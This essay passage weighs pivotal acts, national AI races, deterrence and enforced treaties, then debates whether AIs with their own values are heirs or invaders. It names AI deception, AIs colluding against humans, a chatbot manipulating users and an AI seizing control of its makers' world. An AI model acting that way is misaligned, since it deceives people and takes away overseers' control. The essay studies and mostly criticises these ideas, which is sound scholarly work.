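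Power may not stay dispersed on its own. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1960s, whereas AI is moving into ever larger data centres, because more computing power, data and electricity produce more capable systems. Governments and companies are also restricting closed models more. If these trends continue, the owners of a few data centres may gain far more bargaining power than everyone else, who will have little to trade unless they secure a share beforehand.

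## May anyone seize a decisive lead to prevent something worse?

People who think someone will soon gain control of the world through AI may conclude that they should do it first, or stop everyone else by force. They see this as a rescue. The rescuer might be a company that uses its own advanced AI to shut down all other projects, or a country or alliance that gets far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else.

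In law and moral philosophy, the usual test for defensive force has five conditions. The force must have a just cause, such as an attack that has begun or is about to begin. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work. The harm it does must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. It must have a reasonable chance of success. Those who use it on behalf of others must have the authority to do so. A passer-by meets all five conditions by breaking down a door to get a child out of a burning house, since anyone may act in such an emergency, but not by breaking in because the wiring looks old.

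### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A pivotal act is a single drastic action by the holder of advanced AI that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. His premise is that nobody gets a second try, because a serious mistake in the design of an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no survivors to correct it.

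He doubts that developers can simply decide not to build such an AI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He supposes that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would still catch up eventually, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

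A cautious developer therefore can't solve the problem by building only a weak, safe AI. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest. He also argues that no weak AI could do this. An AI able to stop every rival could also kill everyone, and its builders would have to rely on good design to prevent that.

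His usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. Factories could make new chips, so whoever destroyed the old ones would have to repeat the act or monitor the factories. A pivotal act would so probably give whoever carried it out lasting power over everyone else's research.

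If these premises are all true, humanity survives only if somebody acts, but they don't establish who is permitted to act. The two-year figure matters because it determines how long people have to try anything else, but Yudkowsky gives no data to support it.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already criticised such plans that April in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), after hearing dozens of people argue for them. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let every project continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he rejected the conclusion that the first team with a safe AGI should destroy the other teams' hardware. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them and who can then help regulate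 AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

Critch thought that the intention would do harm even if the company never carried out the plan. The company would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. Staff would start to suspect new colleagues who questioned the plan. When people left, competitors would hear about the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to develop the technology first. Hanson argued that announced takeover plans provoke conflict, and by the same reasoning a leaked plan would too. A team that obtained the technology would also feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

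Critch also argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that a chief executive who employs people willing to attack other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether they will turn on their employer for the same reason. These are all predictions about how people would behave, and Critch gave no cases to support them, but they fit what usually happens when one group learns that another plans to disarm it.

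He thinks humanity should be able to use force in an emergency to shut down an AI that has escaped control, or a reckless country's project, but he objects to AI companies being the ones who prepare for it. He proposes a pivotal process instead of a pivotal act, with many states and companies each carrying out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI.

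Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether citizens could be sure that whoever controlled the system would stay friendly. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures were, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening. He is right that sharing the work does not make it voluntary. If 190 countries installed the system and five refused, the 190 would have to coerce the five or leave their computers unmonitored.

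Sharing the decision still makes mistakes less likely. Suppose that a pivotal act would be a mistake, that ten companies are able to carry it out, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it justified. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. If six of the ten had to agree first, the chance would be about one in 7,000. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, among developers who disagree about which AIs are safe to build. (The six-vote rule could also block an act that really was needed.)

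One of Critch's readers replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts have not committed a fallacy. Most of them, this reader argued, would prefer the United Nations to act but do not expect to persuade it. Another reader questioned a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky shared, suggesting that a safe AI in the lead might protect people by strengthening their defences and shutting down only those AIs that attacked someone. This would violate far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. The same reader later conceded that a cautious project might fall behind less careful ones.

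### Handing the power back

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, he thinks a few people will probably have to act. He considers it "morally imperative" that they not decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals for all time, and that the same would be true of any society today. He therefore argues that these people should end the immediate danger and then hand the remaining decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

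Soares is fairly confident that the rescuers would hand over power as promised. He argues that anyone capable of solving alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he reports that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. But excellent engineers can still be reluctant to give up power. The rescuers would also decide for themselves when the danger had passed and which process was healthy enough to take over, and nobody could make them keep their promise.

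The Roman Republic appointed dictators to handle emergencies. Existing officials chose the dictator, whose term normally lasted no more than six months, and for centuries dictators stepped down. These safeguards failed in 44 BC, when Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A group that carried out a pivotal act would have neither safeguard, because it would appoint itself and set its own term.

Commenters on Soares's essay discussed whether there would be time for anything better. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, guessed that AI would go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them in about one year, or perhaps five. He thought most hopes for governance required something more like fifty years. Another reader replied that arms control can move faster. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and states signed one in 1972, while the New START nuclear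 treaty took about two years.

These examples show that governments can sign an agreement quickly, but they give less reason to expect that it will be enforced. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme. New START did have inspections, but its negotiators could build on decades of earlier nuclear treaties.

### The lead of one country or alliance

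Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over countries without it, and he feared lasting authoritarian rule if China got it first. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also defended the race on safety grounds, arguing that a country a year ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still be six months ahead. It could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

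Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in October 2024. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher, quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, its opponents would be better off giving up the competition than fighting. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

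Amodei has since kept the aim but added a limit on how democracies should use AI. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Because AI helps to build better AI, he thought they might make that lead last. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a year later, he still wanted democracies to use AI for defence, but not in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, such as mass surveillance of their own citizens.

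These proposals need a justification because the lead is supposed to leave other countries unable to refuse the leading country's demands, whereas merely building a better AI wrongs nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that national interest is not enough to justify such a lead. If everyone's welfare counts, a country has a moral reason to race only if its victory would be much better for the world as a whole.

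American officials often speak as though the race had already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in 2025 the government's AI Action Plan called winning the race "imperative". In September 2026 President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American policy has been less consistent than this language, since the government has repeatedly loosened controls on sales of advanced chips to China.

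In public, Chinese officials have talked more about applying AI widely and governing it internationally than about racing. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. This fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet seem to be racing, though they also cite an October 2025 report that people there had begun to talk about superintelligence. The possibility that China is racing in secret is not enough evidence to call the American race defensive.

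### What a race would put at risk

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that this kind of race rhetoric could make cooperation harder even if nobody was racing. They also argued that a real race would encourage developers to neglect safety and that a victory would concentrate power.

Tegmark replies to Amodei that the entente would start a "suicide race", in which, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either reaches the finish. He thinks a race to AGI would be like this because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He would rather have countries develop "tool AI", which people can control, and license AGI only when its makers can show that it is safe. Similarly, regulators already require a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours. Each country would adopt such standards for its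 own benefit, as countries did with medicines.

Supporters of the entente accept that an AI could escape control, so the dispute is mainly about the odds. One of Tegmark's readers suggested comparing the danger of losing control with the danger of permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark's alternative also depends on a clear line between tools and AGI. An obedient coding agent would count as a tool, but such agents are now crucial to building the next generation of AI, so going "full steam ahead" with them could bring AGI closer.

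In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which the United States would consider equally disastrous whether or not China kept control. A government that cared only about national survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%.

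The comparison changes if the goal is humanity's survival. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, the risk to humanity is 10% of 20%, or 2%. If it builds, the risk is 10%. Building would therefore halve the danger to the United States but make the danger to humanity five times as great.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is also bad for the country that runs it, because the winner would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and prevent the few people in charge of that AI from overthrowing the country's own democracy. This argument does not depend on governments caring about humanity. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding is 51%. In the American example, a 15% chance of provoking an equally disastrous war would raise the total risk from building to 23.5%, which is more than the risk from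 holding back.

The argument for racing depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If military power grew gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before the lead became decisive. If it jumped quickly, there would be very little time to make the AI safe, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI ability, on some scale, doubles every month. The leader's AI is then 64 times as capable as its rival's, but only eight times as capable after a three-month pause for safety. If ability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI only 1.4 times as capable, which is very unlikely to be enough to dominate the world.

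A lead can also disappear through theft. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that leading AI companies were generally thought to have reached the second or third of five levels of security, while keeping out the best-equipped governments would require the fifth.

### Deterrence between rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a bid for monopoly because China would not wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They argue that AI powers already deter one another, much as nuclear powers do, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to build a dominating AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, since they would be at that state's mercy if it kept control of the AI and might all die if it lost control.

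Hendrycks and colleagues think this balance needs maintenance. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to which actions, to place large data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Deterrence has a moral advantage over a race for the lead because its purpose is to prevent anyone from becoming dominant, and a state can threaten its rivals' bids for dominance without making its own.

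How well deterrence works depends on how dangerous the state thinks its own project is. Suppose it values dominance at 100, the present balance at 50, its position after sabotage at 40 and a loss of control at 0. Let d be the chance of losing control if nobody stops the project, and s the chance that rivals stop it. The expected value of the attempt is 100(1 − d)(1 − s) + 40s, and the threat of sabotage deters the state if this is below 50.

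| Chance of losing control (d) | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% |

If the state puts the chance of losing control above 50%, it has no reason to try to seize a decisive lead, even if no one threatens it. So a government that dismisses the danger is the hardest to deter, and others have the most reason to fear its project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several ways this could go wrong. Deterrence works only if all the important decision-makers already believe in it. Better security could rule out the milder kinds of sabotage and leave missile strikes as the only threat. One side might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced AI was inside. As chips and methods improve, developers may no longer need data centres large enough to find.

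It is also hard to tell what would justify an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. A rival government could take METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace as a sign that an intelligence explosion had begun, or only that one company had had a good year.

### A treaty with force behind it

Yudkowsky's proposed ban on more capable AI also relies on force, with strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce such a ban. His argument does not support seizing a lead, because the enforcing states would have to obey the same ban.

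Enforcement under an agreement between governments is easier to justify than a pivotal act or deterrence by individual states. Governments could agree in advance on a limit, an inspection, a warning and time to comply. A state would not have to guess what its rivals considered dangerous, and a court or council could hear its side before anyone attacked.

But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force against states that don't, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution. So the Council would never authorise a strike on a data centre in any of those five countries, including the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, against that country's will.

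Strikes on weapons programmes have not always achieved their purpose. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme to build a bomb. A country that lost a data centre to a strike might likewise hide the next one.

The risk of nuclear war also raises a serious question of proportion. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills two billion people, which is 20 million expected deaths. If the data centre would otherwise have a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, leaving it alone means 400 million expected deaths. If that chance is only 0.1%, the figure is eight million, and the strike is the greater danger. The expected deaths are equal at 0.25%, assuming that the strike removes the danger completely. If the owner rebuilt, even a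 much larger risk might not justify the strike.

### Applying the conditions

The traditional standard for a just cause is strict. In the 1840s US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A rival laboratory is not attacking anyone and may sincerely hope to cure diseases. Stopping it could still be justified, just as the police may stop a drunk driver who means no harm, but the danger from one driver does not justify stopping every car on the road. A pivotal act would shut down all other projects, including any that were safe, so its defenders need evidence that practically every such project is dangerous. Those who want an American lead need evidence that China is seeking domination, and China's public conduct does not yet provide that evidence.

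People's judgments about whether seizing a lead is proportionate vary enormously with their forecasts. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI able to perform a pivotal task if the chance of its killing more than a billion people were below 50%. He says this to show how far he thinks researchers are from meeting even this modest standard. Such an AI would be a great improvement to someone nearly certain that everyone will otherwise die, but using it would be monstrous to someone who puts that danger at 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. He could be this strict because scientists had calculated that the real risk was lower. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence, and people whose lives are at stake could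 reasonably object to a gamble based on one group's guess.

Authority is the hardest requirement for a pivotal act to meet. The act differs in two ways from a passer-by's intervention at a burning house, which needs nobody's permission and which defenders can cite as a precedent. Neighbours can see the fire, but most people do not share the forecast that a company carrying out a pivotal act would be relying on. The passer-by also does not control the house afterwards, while the company could end up controlling what everyone else may build. Soares's promise to hand back that control weakens the objection, and so would Critch's process if enough countries joined.

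A government has a better claim to use force than a company, at least on behalf of its own citizens, but it has no mandate from people in other countries, such as India or Brazil, who would also have to live under the result. The weakest part of the case for a national lead is the claim that it is necessary. Supporters assume that governments can recognise superintelligence as a threat to their survival. If governments can do that, they can also recognise that an uncontrolled race threatens all of them, which gives them reason to agree on limits and inspections. Negotiations could fail, but a country that has not seriously tried them cannot claim that racing was its only choice. The greatest difficulty with an enforced treaty is that it may not succeed, because the states that most need restraining have nuclear weapons.

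Believing that AI will improve itself rapidly over a few weeks makes it easier to argue that force is necessary, since there may be no time to persuade anyone. But it also makes force harder to justify, because the group seizing the lead would have had only those few weeks to check that its own AI was safe, and outsiders would have had no chance to examine the evidence. If takeoff is slow, the group can test its AI more thoroughly, but governments also have time to negotiate, and a small lead is less likely to be decisive. The argument for seizing a lead is strongest if events move too fast for a treaty but leave enough time for one group to make a very powerful AI safe. Anyone who expects that situation has a reason to seek an agreement now, before takeoff starts.

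## Are AIs with different values invaders or heirs?

People who would seize a decisive lead usually assume that the future would be lost if AIs with their own values came to control it. Hanson has long disputed this, arguing that people should think of future AIs as descendants instead of fearing them as they would an invading army. Some writers go further and argue that humans ought to make way for AIs. Supporters and critics both call this idea succession, because it treats the replacement of humans as an inheritance rather than a defeat.

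### Fear of a changed future

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson assumes that human culture is very flexible, that over the last 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, ten years would bring as much cultural change as five centuries do now, and people might find their grandchildren as strange as someone from the 1520s would find us. Those grandchildren would be "unaligned" with their elders, and more powerful than them, even if nobody built an AI.

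Hanson sees three main differences between this future and one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everyone and kills them. The AI is made of metal and mathematics, the change comes faster (implausibly fast, he thinks), and a lone AI is less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of the people it has overtaken. The last difference matters most, because property rights would let an older generation retire in peace and live off its investments. Hanson admits that even human descendants might not respect those rights.

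Hanson's *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (May 2023) draws on recorded conversations with people on many sides of the debate. He thought the best single explanation for their disagreements was that some people "other" AIs more, seeing them as an opposing group. Those who feel most loyal to biological humans, he wrote, also tend to expect human values to change slowly, and expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, similar to one another and good at plotting together. People who favour their own race or nation often think of outsiders in much the same way. Hanson argued that it would be puzzling for these opinions to go together if loyalty did not explain them.

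It is less puzzling than Hanson suggests that people hold these opinions together, because some of the opinions support one another. Someone who thinks current training methods could teach AIs to deceive has a reason to expect them to plot in secret too, regardless of that person's loyalties. Hanson accepts that seeing differences can also cause people to "other" AIs, and he offers no measurements that would separate cause from effect.

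Robin Hanson's main argument is about evolution. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live at the same time as they do, but also favours instincts to support descendants, even very different ones. He counts human-level AIs as descendants because they do not yet exist and people will make and teach them. He compares them to space colonists. Hanson thinks it would be a mistake to forbid anyone to leave Earth on the grounds that people in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them, because before anyone has left, the future colonists and the future inhabitants of Earth are equally the descendants of people alive now.

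In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson insists that he means "descendants" literally, though many readers took it as a metaphor. He says that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that was caused by an earlier one and shares its features, including the tendency to cause more things of the same kind. A descendant in this sense doesn't need DNA, so a novel is a descendant of its author, and so are the novels it inspires. AIs are already absorbing as much of human culture as they can.

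An Econlib (2016) review of Hanson's book on brain emulation had already objected that calling emulations our descendants was a philosophical position, not a finding of social science. A reader of the later post asked why anyone should care about descendants in this broad sense, when people love particular children and feel attached to humanity. The question is a good one, because natural selection may explain people's instincts but gives them no reason to follow one instinct instead of another.

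The definition also doesn't settle whether AIs would be dangerous. Hanson's own list of the descendants most worth supporting includes those who least hurt other descendants, so an AI that killed people's children would rank low on it. A couple who knew that their next child would murder its siblings would have good reason not to have it, even though no rivalry exists before the birth.

Hanson's two categories also overlap if takeoff is fast. AIs might take over from humans across ten generations much as children take over from their parents, but if they did so within a few months, they would overtake people who were still alive and using the same land and electricity. Those AIs would be both descendants and rivals, so Hanson's theory predicts that people would feel both indulgence and fear toward them.

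He has since become more eager for the change. In *Don't enslave digital minds*, he argues that the world's dominant culture is drifting into habits that will shrink the population and halt innovation. He thinks digital minds competing in a free economy could restart healthy cultural evolution if people let them develop their own cultures. To him, keeping them servile and tied to human culture looks a lot like slavery.

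This is hard to reconcile with the reassurance in the Quillette essay, where Hanson says that people are giving AIs a taste for laughter, love, law and liberty, which they will pass on to their successors. Strong competition would preserve those traits only if they helped AIs compete. When a reader suggested that dominant digital cultures would wipe humans out, Hanson replied that farmers had not exterminated all foragers. That is true, but foragers survived mostly on land that farmers didn't want.

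### Would human descendants be any better?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered Hanson in January 2024 in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, which divides Hanson's argument into two claims, that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope.

He thinks Hanson is too quick to argue that AIs will be like us. Developers may train AIs to fit into human jobs without giving them human values, just as an actor can play a nurse convincingly without caring about the patients. Laws may also stop protecting people once AIs hold most of the physical power. And fear of someone different is not always prejudice. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, it is reasonable to be afraid when Bob gains power.

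Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. But almost anyone is glad to have the values they were given. If people carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad to have their values too, but this would not show that creating them had been right.

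A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of how things turned out, if they understood it. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have come to see that it was wrong. If so, making slavery permanent would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reason had only a modest influence on how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful thought, and we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants.

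Hanson takes this as a reason to worry less about AIs. It could equally be a reason to worry more about humans, and to try to influence what both will value. Carlsmith thinks such influence need not be brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If someone diverts the boulder towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral rules, nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. He says that today's training methods do not create a mind from scratch, so they raise a more serious worry about brainwashing. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what future people value.

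A reader of the essay raised another of Hanson's points, that AIs may not form a single side. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. Every AI invited to join a plot might expose it. If a plot needed 100 AIs and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be only 37%. But if the 100 were copies of one model that all reasoned alike, the chance of secrecy could be as high as 99%. Another reader thought the argument worked only if many of the AIs were reliably on the humans' side. Otherwise, people might lose just as badly to several quarrelling groups of AIs, as the peoples of Peru lost to Spaniards who fought one another.

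### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the most explicit argument for succession in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for joy and love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and bodily decay.

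Shiller then argues from a principle most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves slightly by making future generations much worse off. This holds even when our choice changes who will be born. A policy that worsens climate change, for example, also affects who meets and has children, so the people who later suffer from it would not have existed otherwise. They can't complain that it made them worse off, yet the policy still seems wrong. Shiller concludes that it must be wrong because future lives will go worse, whoever lives them. For the same reason, he argues, we should make future lives much better when we would give up little to do so.

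If artificial lives could be far better than human ones and use fewer resources, he continues, we should let our species die out and give the resources to them. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans with a well-being of 5 each, for a total of 50 billion, or a hundred billion artificial people with a well-being of 9 each, for a total of 900 billion.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He expects humanity to end through smaller generations or a gradual switch to artificial children, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children. A population of eight billion that halved every thirty years would take about a thousand years to fall to one person. His argument therefore doesn't support an AI that removes humans within weeks, or a company that builds one.

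The argument is also weaker than it looks as a case for complete extinction. Shiller allows that small human communities might remain for the sake of diversity. His case for keeping them small depends on competition for the Earth's resources, but artificial people who did not need air or soil could live elsewhere. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation spread around the Sun would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to humans.

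Others rely more on comparing AIs to children than on adding up well-being. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of the trial-and-error training method called reinforcement learning, says that we guide and teach children instead of controlling them like machines, and that AI will be no different. Kulveit (2025) quotes this remark in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, along with one by Daniel Faggella, who hopes for an AI "above man as man is above rodents". Faggella's interview series "Worthy Successor" defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future of life. Hanson was a guest on the episode *A Successor Must be Adaptive*.

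Such talk has spread beyond philosophers. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. But he expected them to upload their own minds to computers, and hoping to live on as software is different from agreeing to be replaced.

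The comparison with children supports a weaker conclusion than the people who make it want. Parents usually give up control gradually, to children who share most of their emotions, and they decide only for their own family. An heir who takes a house while its owners still live there is stealing it. Faggella's comparison with rodents also assumes that superior minds have a better claim to the future. Few people accept this among humans, since being a genius doesn't give someone a right to a neighbour's house.

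Creating artificial minds need not mean replacing people. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making them could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we died. People who also had human children could still benefit in this way.

AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI can be wronged, for instance because it can suffer, and whether people should be content to let it shape the future. The answers can differ, since a cruel dictator can suffer but should not rule. Christiano thought the second question deserved serious study, because some AIs that did not share our goals might still make good use of the universe. Knowing how to build such an AI would give people a fallback if alignment failed.

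### Objections to succession

Yudkowsky's main objection is value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best experience and repeat it for ever, which few people would regard as a good future. If he is right, an AI that inherited most of human culture could still be a terrible heir. Hanson expects AIs to keep many human legacies, but doesn't say how many would be enough.

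Consciousness is another difficulty. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of happy AIs is worth 10, and a future without feeling is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the AIs can feel anything, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 2. Waiting to find out, and replacing humanity only if the AIs can feel, has an expected value of (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 1), or 2.8. Even if the delay destroyed a tenth of all value, waiting would be worth about 2.5. But if waiting would not settle the question, replacing humanity still has a higher expected value than keeping a human future (2 against 1), despite the 80% chance that the AIs feel nothing. Many people would reject expected-value reasoning before accepting that conclusion.

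People alive today also have a claim. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. He thinks humans could become far wiser, individually and together, before deciding anything so final. He also accuses successionists of switching between the easily defended claim that some handover might be desirable one day and the much harder one that whatever handover happens by default will be good.

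Most of Kulveit's essay explains why succession ideas spread, whether or not they are true. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete, dread extinction, want to be on the winning side and believe that progress is usually good. An ideology that presents AI's victory as a noble inheritance relieves all these tensions. Kulveit expects it to draw on familiar material, such as disgust at human cruelty, analogies with civil rights, and claims about the direction of history. AIs may spread it too, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious can gain their protection.

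Kulveit's account is plausible, but it includes no data on what successionists feel, and a comforting belief can still be true. Hanson's account of "othering" has the same limitation. Hanson explains why people might fear AIs without good reason and Kulveit why they might welcome them without good reason, but neither explanation shows whether a particular AI would make a good heir.

### The people who love paperclips

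In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) considers what we would owe to AIs whose values we don't share. Clippy is his name for Yudkowsky's imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would behave much the same way, since the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure in some other form. Valuing pleasure over paperclips is therefore not enough to make someone safe to live with. They must also be "nice", which for Carlsmith means giving other people's wishes some weight of their own, and so having a reason not to kill strangers even when they could get away with it.

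He then separates two worries about AIs with the wrong values. One is that they will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that they will steer the future by their values and leave it almost worthless. People often combine these worries because an AI with the right values would raise neither.

To separate them, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. The group appeared in the 1960s and has been growing since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They have neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the rich ones own warehouses. By ordinary liberal standards this is nobody else's business, just as nobody thinks the police should stop their neighbours from collecting stamps, listening to noise music or watching bad television.

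Next, suppose that the paperclip-lovers are cleverer and more productive than everyone else. They make other people richer and healthier, and every trade is voluntary, but they gain more and more power. Say they start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 7% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 120 years, they own half of everything, and everyone else is about 35 times as rich as at the start. After about 240 years, they own 99%, and everyone else is about 1,200 times as rich. Carlsmith stipulates that they will keep respecting the law and other people's ample property, but most of the resources in the universe will become paperclips.

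The paperclip-lovers in this story outcompete others without invading anyone. If they had broken into homes to kill people, the victims would have had the right to use force in self-defence, and a country could have fought back as it would against any invader. Being outcompeted does not give people that right. Carlsmith compares the contest for distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land, and notes that the galaxies do not belong to us now. He still thinks turning nearly all of them into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. People may compete hard to prevent it by earning, persuading and voting, but they would become the aggressors if they attacked a peaceful group for having different tastes.

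Whether AIs are invaders depends on what they do to other people, and having different values does not by itself make them invaders. But AIs that aren't invaders are not necessarily heirs with a right to everything. Carlsmith's rules would let humans keep their own property and compete for the rest.

### Boundaries and meddling

Carlsmith bases his judgement on boundaries, the norms of bodily safety, property, consent and sovereignty that let agents with different values live side by side. Some preferences are for upholding these norms, such as a wish that nobody should steal. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for those about what other people do within their own space, such as a wish that the neighbours would stop collecting stamps. Theories that rank whole worlds as better or worse usually imply meddling preferences, because what people do in their own space is part of the world being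 ranked.

Respect for boundaries has limits. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that owning a place does not entitle anyone to torture children or captive digital minds there. Crossing one boundary is often justified because someone is violating another inside it, as when outsiders intervene in a country to stop a genocide.

He uses this distinction to examine a conversation between Yudkowsky and the podcast host Lex Fridman. To help Fridman see the situation as an AI might, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Yudkowsky suggested that taking over would be "world optimization" and not "world domination". He agreed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter the aliens on his way out.

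Carlsmith noticed that, to make taking over attractive in his thought experiment, Yudkowsky gave the aliens wars or something like factory farming. Many people would accept some force to stop such cruelty. If the aliens were peaceful and merely spent everything on paperclips, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, perhaps escaping to another planet. Yudkowsky told Fridman that the aliens wanted the world to be one way and he wanted it to be another. For a liberal, this doesn't justify taking over, since almost any two neighbours want the world to be different ways. The phrase "world optimization" obscures the difference between rescuing victims and rearranging other people's property.

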